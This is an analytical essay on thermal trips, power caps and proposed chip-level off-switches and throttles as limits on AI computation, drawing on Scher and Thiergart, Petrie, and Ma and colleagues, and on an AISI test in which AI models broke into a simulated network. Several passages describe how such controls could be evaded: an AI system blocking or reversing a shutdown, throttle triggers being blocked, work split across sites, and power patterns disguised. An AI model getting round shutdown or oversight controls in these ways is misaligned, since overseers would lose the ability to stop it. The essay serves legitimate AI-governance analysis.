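| AMD Athlon MP, 1.2 GHz | Sensor on the chip, protective circuit on the motherboard | Died within a fraction of a second, at almost 300 °C |

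This was a test of one processor of each kind, but a rough calculation shows why the Athlons had so little time. Their chips had an area of about 128 mm². If the silicon was 0.7 mm thick, it took about 0.14 joules to heat it by one degree. At 70 watts, with almost no heat escaping, the temperature would rise by

70 / 0.14 = 500 °C per second

A chip that started at 60 °C would pass 125 °C after 0.13 seconds.

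The Athlon MP is the most useful case because its sensor was in the right place and Siemens, which made the motherboard, had assured the testers that the protection worked. When the processor failed anyway, Siemens's engineers told Tom's Hardware that the sensor could track a rise of only 1 °C per second. That might be fast enough when a fan fails and the heatsink warms slowly, but it was about 500 times too slow for a missing heatsink. The protection was apparently in working order, but it did not meet the fifth condition for a cutoff, which is to act before the damage is done.

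AMD responded within weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *A New Kind Of Fast* (2002), it presented a circuit that read the on-chip sensor at very short intervals and cut the power at about 85 °C, and sent motherboard makers a new thermal guide. On one of the new boards, made by Soltek, the user had to activate the protection with a jumper, a small removable connector. If the jumper was in the wrong position, the processor would have seemed to work normally but had no protection.

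AMD's next design, reviewed in Tom's Hardware's *Barton's Here* in 2003, still had its protective circuit on the motherboard rather than in the processor. Intel's approach was safer because every chip came with the trip, so protection didn't depend on another company's motherboard. Current processors like the Core Series 3 have both the sensor and the trip on the chip.

### An electronic trip is not a Curie-point switch

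In a magnetic soldering iron, the alloy's loss of magnetism opens the switch by itself. A processor needs a chain of circuits. A sensor turns the temperature into an electrical signal, another circuit compares that signal with the threshold, and a third sends the power supply a shutoff command.

The last step depends on parts outside the processor. For an older model, Intel requires the motherboard to remove the core voltage within a set time after THERMTRIP# becomes active. If a transistor in the voltage regulator failed in the "on" state, the processor could send the signal correctly and still receive power. It would have stopped calculating, which normally stops most of the heating, but a short circuit in the chip could keep heating it.

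Under the IAEA's definitions the trip is an active device, because it needs electricity to work. Losing all power is harmless, since a chip without power doesn't heat itself. A partial fault is dangerous if the calculating circuits keep running but the sensor reads too low or the signal doesn't get through. In a computer where THERMTRIP# travels along a wire on the motherboard, a break in the wire would leave the voltage high at the receiving end, which means "no trip". In the Karlsruhe reactor design, by contrast, a broken wire would have dropped the absorber rods.

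The electronic trip, however, is much faster than any magnetic switch could be. Even a chip heating at 500 °C per second warms by only 0.0005 °C in the microsecond that Intel's circuits take to respond to the signal.

### Settings that firmware can reach

The datasheet for the Core Series 3 lists a second emergency shutdown besides THERMTRIP#. Internal thermal sensors have a "catastrophic" trip point, and Intel states that crossing it turns the system off "unconditionally". That word describes what happens after the crossing, so it doesn't rule out disabling or changing the trip point beforehand.

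The source code of coreboot, an open-source alternative to a manufacturer's BIOS, contains a setting for Intel systems named "Catastrophic Power-Down Enable" and another that locks it. The names suggest that firmware can turn this kind of shutdown on or off until the setting is locked. According to a manual on ManualsOnline, the BIOS on an older Intel chipset also set the trip temperature at startup and could then lock it.

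These settings show that firmware may still be able to change a limit that the operating system can't. They don't show that firmware can disable THERMTRIP#, which is a separate trip. A lock of this kind protects the setting only if the firmware applies it at every startup. Intel's Boot Guard feature checks whether anyone has altered the first part of the BIOS, but computer makers choose whether to enable it.

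Security research has shown that an attacker who can change a processor's voltage can cause errors or permanent damage. Plundervolt, an attack disclosed in 2019, used highly privileged software to lower the voltage of some Intel processors until they made errors, even in calculations that the hardware was supposed to protect. Intel responded with updates that let computer makers lock the voltage control. PMFault, published in 2023, involved a server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely. An attacker who controlled it could permanently damage the processor by changing its voltage.

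A thermal trip offers little protection against either attack. Lowering the voltage makes a chip run cooler, and too high a voltage may damage it before it gets hot enough to trigger the trip. The management controller is also a way around the operating system's restrictions, so anyone who wants to keep an AI system away from a server's protective settings has to secure both that controller and the main processor.

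### Could a Curie-point part do the job?

Curie-point switches for these temperatures already exist. element14, an electronics distributor, describes a family of them in a sponsored article. They use a ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and the maker adjusts its Curie temperature by adding small amounts of other materials. The switches are available with trip points from −10 to +130 °C, accurate to ±2.5 °C, and among other uses they turn off the heater in rice cookers.

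The contacts are two thin strips of iron-nickel alloy, called reeds, sealed in a glass tube of inert gas. Below the trip temperature, a permanent magnet and the ferrite magnetise the reeds so that their tips attract each other and touch. When the ferrite reaches its Curie temperature, the attraction disappears and the reeds spring apart. A weakened magnet would also open the switch, which is the safe way to fail. Another version closes when hot and could in principle activate a signal like FORCEPR#, but a weak magnet might keep it from ever closing, so it would be a poor choice for a cutoff.

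The temperature range suits a chip, but the size of the part doesn't. A ferrite switch has to sit on the chip's package or heatsink, and heat takes time to spread through it. For a slab heated from one side, the time constant is roughly

τ ≈ 0.4 × *d*² / α

where *d* is the thickness and α measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. For ferrite, α is about 1 mm² per second, so a piece 2 mm thick has a time constant of about 1.6 seconds. The layers between it and the chip add to this, so 2 seconds is a reasonable estimate and may be optimistic.

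If the chip heats at a steady rate, the ferrite's temperature eventually lags the chip's by that rate multiplied by 2 seconds. How much this matters depends on the fault. As an illustration, a 350-watt GPU with a chip and card about the size of the H100's might have silicon that needs about 1 joule to warm by one degree and a heatsink that needs about 500.

| Fault | How fast the chip heats | What the ferrite does |
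|---|---|---|
| The airflow stops, but the heatsink stays on | 350 / 500 = 0.7 °C per second | Trails the chip by about 1.4 °C |
| The chip loses contact with its heatsink | 350 / 1 = 350 °C per second | Warms by about 1 °C while the chip goes from 85 to 125 °C |

In the second case, the chip gains those 40 degrees in only 0.11 seconds. This estimate favors the ferrite switch because it assumes the switch is still in good contact with the chip. Tom's Hardware's *5 New SocketA Boards With UltraATA/100* raised the same objection to the sensors some manufacturers were placing underneath AMD's processors, warning that the chip might be dead before the sensor got hot enough to trip.

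Hot spots are even harder to detect. If one square millimetre of the chip produced an extra 2 watts, it would become roughly 10 °C hotter than the surrounding silicon within about 10 milliseconds. But the total power would rise by less than 1%, and the outside of the package would warm by only a fraction of a degree, which is too little for a switch there to detect, however quickly it responded.

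The temperature difference between the silicon and the package also grows with the power the chip draws. If the thermal resistance between them is 0.05 °C per watt, the silicon is 17.5 °C hotter than the package at 350 watts but only 5 °C hotter at 100 watts. A switch on the package that opened at 80 °C would trip when the silicon reached 97.5 °C at 350 watts, but 85 °C at 100 watts. Setting the switch high enough to avoid false trips under light loads would therefore let the chip run hotter under heavy ones.

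The ferrite switches in element14's article handle signals of up to 6 watts. A 350-watt card running on 12 volts draws about 29 amperes, too much for such a switch to interrupt directly. The switch could carry the small current that holds a larger relay closed, as in the Karlsruhe design. The server would then lose power if the ferrite got too hot or the wire broke. But the relay's contacts could weld shut, and the designer would have to make sure no program could energise the relay by another route.

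A ferrite switch on the heatsink would therefore make sense only as a backup against slow faults, such as a failed fan or a blocked air duct. It would trip at a temperature higher than the heatsink reaches in normal use, after the chip's own protections had failed to act. The switch would share no sensor, firmware or silicon with those protections, so a fault in the chip would be unlikely to disable both.

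## Could a limit on heat or power restrict what an AI system computes?

Thermal protection in a computer exists to save the hardware, but it could conceivably also restrict what an AI system does. A chip needs electricity to calculate, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a limit on heat or power would limit calculation, whatever the program. This works to some extent for very large computations. But some serious harm takes very little computing, and that computing produces the same heat as harmless work.

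### What a power cap guarantees

The rate at which a computer works is

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

The second factor is the computer's efficiency, measured in operations per joule, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. A watt is one joule per second, so at the chip's peak rate this is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule.

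If the cables into a data centre can deliver only 6 MW, no program can get more than about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second from the H100s inside, and we can be sure of this without examining any of the programs. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that reach 40% of their top speed, would take about 580 days on the roughly 5,000 H100s that 6 MW can power. The same run would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, which need about 130 MW.

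A circuit breaker can enforce such a cap without any software. It acts directly on the energy, and a program can't change the setting of a purely mechanical breaker, so it meets the second and third conditions for a cutoff about as well as the heater's magnetic switch does. It fails the first condition, that a cutoff should trip on the hazard itself. A breaker trips on excess current, which is a hazard to the cables, but the danger from an AI system depends on what it uses the computing for.

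### Better cooling defeats a temperature limit

A Curie-point switch responds to temperature, which is a worse measure of computing than power because it also depends on the cooling. Once a chip's temperature has settled,

chip temperature = coolant temperature + watts × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees the chip warms for each watt it gives off. The values below are illustrative, and the last column shows how much power the chip could draw before tripping a switch at 85 °C.

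| Cooling | Thermal resistance | Chip temperature at 350 W | Power at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at 30 °C | 0.15 °C per watt | 82.5 °C | 367 W |
| Liquid at 30 °C | 0.07 °C per watt | 54.5 °C | 786 W |
| Chilled liquid at 10 °C | 0.07 °C per watt | 34.5 °C | 1,071 W |

At 350 watts the chip does the same work in all three rows, but its temperature varies by 48 °C. An owner who replaced the fan with chilled liquid could nearly triple the power without approaching the switch's trip temperature. The switch could also trip during harmless work if dust blocked the air duct.

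A temperature cutoff is enough to protect a chip, since a well-cooled chip is in no danger. A limit on computing, however, has to measure watts, and it works only if the owner can't bring in power by another route, such as a generator behind the building.

### Harmful work gives off the same heat

The example heater and the Karlsruhe reactor switch both normally operate at least 30 °C below their trip points, and only a fault should raise the temperature that far.

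AI chips have no such gap between ordinary and dangerous computing. They are expensive, so their owners try to keep them busy, and a busy chip already runs close to its thermal limit. To stop a dangerous computation on a busy chip, a cutoff would have to be set below the chip's normal power, where it would stop ordinary work too. An attacker could also draw less power than an honest customer by using a lightly loaded machine.

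Power readings can reveal little about a computation's purpose. Scher and Thiergart, for example, expect a model to look very similar from the outside whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. They see this as an advantage, because a government might let foreign inspectors measure its chips' power draw if the readings would not reveal what it was asking its models about national security. If they are right about the similarity, a breaker that responds to power draw could not block the cybersecurity questions while allowing the sports questions.

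A power cap can therefore limit only how much an AI system computes. That could still be worthwhile if larger computations were more dangerous, and many proposals for regulating AI do use the size of a training run as a rough indicator of risk. Scher and Thiergart use it for lack of a better one, but call it "a highly imperfect proxy" because a trained model can do harm with far less computing than its training took.

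### The same power does more work each year

A cap in watts fixes only one of the two factors in the formula. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year and better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. If both trends continued and their effects multiplied, the 580-day training run would shrink as follows under the same 6 MW cap.

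| Years from now | With better chips only | With better chips and training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 days | 580 days |
| 1 | 360 days | 120 days |
| 2 | 230 days | 25 days |
| 3 | 140 days | 5 days |

To keep its original effect, the cap would have to fall by almost 80% a year. After three years it would be about 54 kilowatts, roughly what 50 American homes use. The two growth rates are estimates from 2024 or earlier and may not hold, but even in the slower column, the cap loses three-quarters of its effect in three years.

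This matters less if the goal is to hold back whoever has the most powerful models at a given time. Everyone gains from better chips and methods, so a developer with 130 MW would still be ahead of one with 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart accept that watching the largest users of computing may then be enough. But the cap fails if the goal is to prevent a fixed ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network, because the power needed for it keeps falling.

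Physics does limit how far efficiency can rise. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The bit has lost entropy, a measure of the number of states it could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to gain at least as much. At an absolute temperature *T*, the least heat that can do this is

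*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (27 °C), *E* is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A supply of 1,000 watts would therefore allow

1,000 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ erasures per second

An operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, Landauer's limit would be 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, about 400,000 times what H100s achieve with the same power. If chips' efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, they would take more than 27 years to reach that limit. The limit also applies only to erasure, so a computer that could run every step backwards might in theory exceed it. Landauer's limit is a sound physical guarantee but far too loose to restrict any AI system in use today.

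### Running for longer, or in more places

A cap on power limits how fast a system computes, but not how much it computes in total. A program with a tenth of the power can do the same job in ten times as long. The delay may be useful, for instance if defenders need a week to repair a flaw. An electricity meter that cut the supply after a fixed number of kilowatt-hours would also limit the total, but only at one site.

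Spreading the work over several sites avoids both kinds of limit. Scher and Thiergart imagine someone splitting a training run for 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. The chips have to exchange large amounts of data, and slow links between sites leave them idle some of the time. Suppose this makes the run 30% more expensive, which Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford. If the entire 30% were extra time, the 29-day run would take about 38 days, and no site would exceed 6 MW.

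The work of running a finished model is even easier to divide. Two copies working on separate tasks don't need to exchange anything, so they can run in different countries.

### A break-in that cost $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured how cheaply AI models can carry out one kind of serious attack. Its test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The running times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

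| Model | Successful runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours (median) | $168 (median) |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released model. No one was defending the network, either. The safeguards hardly matter to the question of power, though, because that question depends on how much computing the attack takes once a model attempts it.

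The cost can be used to make a rough estimate of the energy. If the $168 paid for chips like the H100 at $3 an hour, it would have bought 56 chip-hours, equivalent to fewer than four chips running for 15.4 hours. At 1.2 kilowatts each, they would have used about 67 kilowatt-hours, enough to charge an electric car, and drawn an average of 4.4 kilowatts, about as much as four American homes.

The real figure could be lower, since the price may include a profit, or higher if OpenAI sells the computing at a loss. A model this capable probably needs more than four chips to hold it and shares them among many customers. A 6 MW data centre could supply enough computing for about 1,400 such attacks at the same time, or 140 if the estimate is ten times too low. A power cap tight enough to prevent even one attack would shut down nearly every useful AI service on the site.

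Prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for $0.0004 a question.

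If the cost of the AISI attack fell at the same rate, it would be about $13 after one year and $1 after two. This is only an illustration, because none of the five tests involves hacking. In AISI's own results, which are a more direct comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in for about 40% of what its predecessor needed.

The Epoch AI estimate measures cost, so it doesn't show how fast energy use is falling. A price can drop because each answer takes less electricity, because chips get cheaper, or because competitors appear. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability and then lose it to competition, which would lower the price without saving energy. Estimates also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures from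 about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

### What power readings and thermal images can reveal

Power and heat are much more useful for finding large AI projects than for stopping small tasks. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a training run on 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as about 120,000 American homes. They suggest that intelligence agencies could look for this demand on the power grid and also search for off-grid private generators.

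Satellites with infrared cameras could help as well. Most buildings warm and cool over the day, but a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures because its chips and cooling run constantly. Scher and Thiergart think thermal imaging of this kind could be ready in less than a year. It would show that a building was probably full of working computers, but not whether they were running AI. At the time of the study, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centres used.

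These methods are much less useful if someone divides the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a site with 5,000 H100s draws too little power to stand out, since about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 MW. Some naval reactors can generate over 100 MW, so a government could probably hide the power supply too. More efficient chips will make hiding easier. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips, starting at the few factories that can make them, and to search for data centres as a supplement.

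Inspectors can learn more when a site's owner has declared it. Power accounting, for example, compares the electricity a data centre uses with what its declared chips should need. If a site with 5,000 declared H100s drew 7 MW instead of 6, the extra megawatt could be powering about 800 undeclared ones, though it could also have an innocent explanation. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is difficult when a site has both old and new chips, or runs other computing alongside AI.

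Power readings might also distinguish training a model from using one. Training often makes thousands of chips start and pause together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. Training also tends to keep chips busier. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, chips run at 40% of their top speed during training and 20% when the model is in use.

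Someone who wanted to hide a training run could imitate the other pattern. Adding servers gradually would smooth out the jump at the start. Slowing the chips from 40% to 20% would double the length of the run or the number of chips it needed, which a determined government might accept. Researchers have identified programs from such measurements, but nobody in their experiments was trying to fool them.

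Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make deception harder. Inspectors would first get temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips were doing approved work, and would record the power draw and network traffic while it ran. After that, they would check only that new measurements stayed close to the recorded pattern, and could ask to see the code again if they didn't. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be feasible within two years, although they don't know how steady the patterns would be. Every major change to the work would also require a new recording.

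Even a perfect match would confirm only that the chips were still running the approved model. If someone used that model for a break-in like the one in AISI's test, the power readings would probably look normal.

### Cutting the supply

Cutting power to a data centre stops every computation inside it, harmful or not. Scher and Thiergart list this among their methods as "emergency chip shutdown". They are interested in it as a way to prove that chips aren't taking part in a forbidden training run, since chips can't do so without power. Another country could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, perhaps with thermal imaging. Scher and Thiergart consider the method highly feasible in less than a year because it needs no new technology.

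Cutting power to a data centre is harder than unplugging a heater, because engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once, and generators follow. Scher and Thiergart therefore specify that the operator must disconnect both the main and the backup supply, and that anyone checking must know what generators are on the site. An engineer could put the breaker after the point where the supplies join, so that opening it would cut off all of them. The third condition also applies to the breaker's controls. If the same network carried the AI system's traffic and the commands to the breaker, the system might be able to block or reverse a shutdown.

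The main drawback is that everything else in the building stops too. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI systems may support critical services and that other important computing may share the site. They recommend keeping AI chips in separate facilities so that a shutdown does less damage. An operator could also unplug only the AI servers and let inspectors or cameras confirm it. In one of their examples, the chips have been taken out of their racks and stacked on a table.

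Cutting a data centre's power also stops a model only at that site. If someone has copied the model to another data centre, it can keep running there, possibly with little delay. Scher and Thiergart want strong security to keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in a few known places. Some researchers propose off-switches inside the chips, which would work wherever the chips were.

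Someone also has to open the breaker. In the IAEA's classification it is a Category D device, which does nothing until it receives a signal. Heat can't provide that signal, so it has to come from something else, such as the system's outputs or a report from a victim. In the fastest of AISI's runs, people would have had a little over five hours to notice the attack, find where the model was running and cut the power.

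## How close do proposed hardware limits for AI chips come to a passive cutoff?

A limit built into each AI chip would still apply if the chip were moved, whereas a breaker at a data centre stops only the chips in that building. One recent design would stop a chip that hasn't recently received permission to run, and another would slow a chip down on command. Both act beneath the software, as a magnetic switch acts beneath a heater's controller. But neither can detect harm, so a person or another program has to judge when to use it.

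### Permission to keep running

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing a data packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. If a routing block stops working, data no longer arrives where it should and the chip's calculations fail.

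Each block stores a number called its usage allowance and works like this:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, so the operation that the block controls doesn't work yet.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip sends it to an authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. An authoriser who approves signs the nonce with a secret key and sends back the result, called a licence.
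4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Every operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the block stops until another licence arrives.

The signatures use public-key cryptography, in which one key makes signatures and a different key can only check them. The checking key is wired into the chip, so software can't replace it. The chip doesn't hold the signing key, so no one can steal it from there. The nonce stops people from reusing old licences. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ nonces. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any of those is about 10⁻²⁵.

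Engineers call this arrangement a deadman's switch. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The authoriser can instead stop the chip by no longer sending licences.

Petrie's chip eventually stops if it loses its connection, so the design is fail-safe against that fault. The Karlsruhe reactor switch was similar, because the absorber rods dropped if its magnets stopped holding them. The chip needs no outside input to stop, which is as near as these designs come to the IAEA's idea of a passive device. But the Karlsruhe magnets let go because the sodium was too hot, while a security block stops after a set number of operations, whether or not they were dangerous. The "intelligence" needed to tell dangerous operations from ordinary ones has to come from outside the chip.

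### Why thousands of blocks?

Petrie expects attackers to have physical access to the chip. The main adversary in the paper is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Its engineers might disturb the voltage just as a block checks a signature, or rewire a circuit with an ion beam. They would have to defeat every one of a chip's thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside it, whereas a single lock would require only one success per chip.

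Suppose a voltage glitch had a 90% chance of defeating any one block. If the blocks failed independently, the chance of defeating 1,000 of them in one attempt would be

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶

Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

But the calculation does not hold if the blocks have a common-cause failure, as with reactor rods that a distorted core could jam all at once. Someone who stole the signing key could issue valid licences to every block. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

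Redundancy also makes the chip less reliable, because any block that wrongly stops can spoil the chip's calculations. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping in a year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance that at least one did. Reactor designers face the same problem when they wire many thermostatic switches in series.

### How long should a licence last?

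A chip can keep working after the authoriser stops renewing its licence, until it uses up its allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give the owner time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in on a storage device. But in AISI's test, the fastest break-in took a little over five hours. A chip with two days of allowance left could complete nine attacks of that length before it stopped.

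Hour-long licences would be quick enough to interrupt such an attack, but they would also stop every chip whenever the network failed for more than an hour. A longer licence would let a chip keep working through a longer outage, but would also let it run for longer after someone decided to stop it. A heater's magnetic switch avoids this trade-off because it needs no messages to stay closed. The licence's allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so a chip running at half speed could make it last twice as long.

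### Slowing the chip through its memory

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University consider a complete shutdown too drastic when nobody is sure that an AI system is dangerous. They designed four controls that slow AI work by restricting the chip's memory, so that the calculating circuits spend more of their time waiting for data. The controls don't require changes to those circuits.

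Three of the controls act on the L2 cache, which stores recently used data for the whole chip. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller and faster store inside each core. The team tested all four on a simulated NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, running the main calculations of a language model.

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The table shows how much each phase slows when a control cuts its resource to one-eighth or multiplies the cache's delay by eight. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

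| Control | What it does | Loss while reading | Loss while writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 delay | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | Limits how often the cache can respond | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Limits how many parts of the memory can respond at once | 63% | 17% | None |

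While reading a prompt, the chip reuses the same data, so a smaller cache forces it to repeatedly fetch that data from the slower main memory. While writing, it does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so it sits idle during a delay. No single control slows both phases severely, so a designer would want the L2 delay and at least one of the others.

If two controls each halved the chip's speed and acted independently, using both would leave a quarter of it. Ma and colleagues found that most pairs left more than a quarter, because one bottleneck hid the other. A few pairs left less. For example, shrinking the cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory at the same time reduces the chip's speed more than it otherwise would.

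Each control changes its setting in one clock cycle. The chip's speed then settles within about 5,000 cycles for the shared-memory control and 80,000 for the cache-size control, which takes longer because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, that is about 4 and 57 microseconds.

The team also tested how much the controls slowed other work, using six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. Most slowed far less than the language model did, but one simulation program that relies on shared memory was an exception. By contrast, turning off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything. The results for the controls are encouraging, but the six were small sample programs, and a hospital's or a weather service's software might depend on the cache much more.

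An 80% loss of speed makes a task take five times as long. If all 15.4 hours of the median AISI break-in were spent waiting for the model, the break-in would take 77 hours on a throttled chip. That is the best case for the defenders, because some of the time is probably spent waiting for other computers. An attacker could also switch to unthrottled chips or spread independent tasks over five times as many throttled ones.

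Ma and colleagues expect that an AI system would gain little by rewriting its own low-level code to get around the throttle, because the code in their tests already adapts well to the memory available. The system could switch to a smaller model that runs faster, but they would count that as a success, since the smaller model should be less capable.

### What the throttle assumes

Ma and colleagues' threat model covers an AI agent that can run code, modify its own GPU programs and interact with the operating system, and a person with physical access to the chip. They assume that neither can alter the hardware on the chip and that no software can reach the controls. Petrie's design, by contrast, is meant to resist physical attacks on the chip.

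They also assume that something else detects the danger, and they mention two possibilities. A classifier on the chip might recognise harmful behaviour, which would depend on advances in understanding how AI models work internally, or a trusted authority might send a signed trigger from outside. A classifier would probably be a trained network itself, so a limit that depended on it, like the controller it was supposed to restrain, would be hard to predict in unfamiliar conditions.

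An outside trigger has a different weakness. The chip runs at full speed until the trigger arrives, so anyone who blocks the message defeats the throttle. Ma and colleagues expect attackers to try this and require a cryptographic check, but the check can only reject forged triggers, not deliver blocked ones. Petrie's switch works the opposite way, stopping the chip when no message arrives.

A designer could combine the two by slowing the chip whenever its licence expired. The research organisation RAND has described a similar scheme in which a GPU without a current licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A late message would slow the work greatly but not stop it.

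### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records, refusing customers, export controls, on-site inspections |
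| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Off-switches, counting operations on the chip, remote disabling |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Several parties jointly approving a training run, built-in limits on data exchange between chips |

The deployable mechanisms do not change the chip's design. They rely on companies and governments to monitor how people use chips or decide who gets them. A limit that works without their cooperation still needs research.

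FlexHEG, another design on Ansari's list, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, and can enforce rules such as a maximum number of operations. A single case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has measured how much FlexHEG would slow the chip.

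According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either against physical attack, by April 2026. No public prototype of an off-switch seems to have appeared since. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that resists attacks on its power supply and timing. But even if each block needed four times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only 2% of an H100's transistors.

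Location checks have progressed further. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports a demonstration on H100s that uses the time a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. NVIDIA will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Such a check can reveal smuggling, but it doesn't stop a chip from running.

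The US Congress has also concentrated on tracking. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The start-up lock would have been a simple kind of off-switch. By June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, was proposing chip-security rules for the annual defence bill. The rules required checks for illegal diversion, but under one clause, nothing in them directs the government to require "a kill switch".

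Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiators were still working on the wording in November. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced it in July. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and that fines could reach $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. It doesn't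 prescribe a chip design, so a company could presumably comply with software or a switch in its data centre.

### The designs against the five conditions

The scores below are inferences from the published designs, based on the conditions for a heater's cutoff. For a chip, the second condition concerns calculation instead of energy.

| Condition | Embedded off-switch | Memory throttle | Guarantee processor |
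|---|---|---|---|
| Trips on the hazard itself | No. It trips when the allowance runs out | No. It waits for a trigger | No. It can check only stand-ins, such as the number of operations |
| Acts directly on what the hazard needs | Yes. It stops the calculation | Partly. It slows the calculation | Yes. It can block the chip's data |
| Out of the AI system's reach | Yes, if the signing keys are safe | Yes, if nobody can block the trigger | Yes, if the case and the keys are safe |
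| Safe once tripped | Only if the work can stop | More often, since the work continues slowly | Only if the work can stop |
| Acts before the damage | Perhaps days after the decision | Microseconds after the trigger | Quickly, but only if the danger breaks a rule it can check |

All three do well on the second and third conditions, at least on paper, and all three fail the first.

### Who or what pulls the trigger?

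A hot alloy opens a heater's switch whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. An engineer set the cutoff temperature in advance by choosing the alloy, so nobody has to agree during the emergency on what counts as too hot. Petrie's switch needs a key holder to withhold a licence, and Petrie's paper leaves open how that person or organisation should decide. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way for people affected by AI agents to help govern them, also uses licences that expire. It places the judgement of whether an agent has done harm outside the chip, on the grounds that hardware can't make that judgement.

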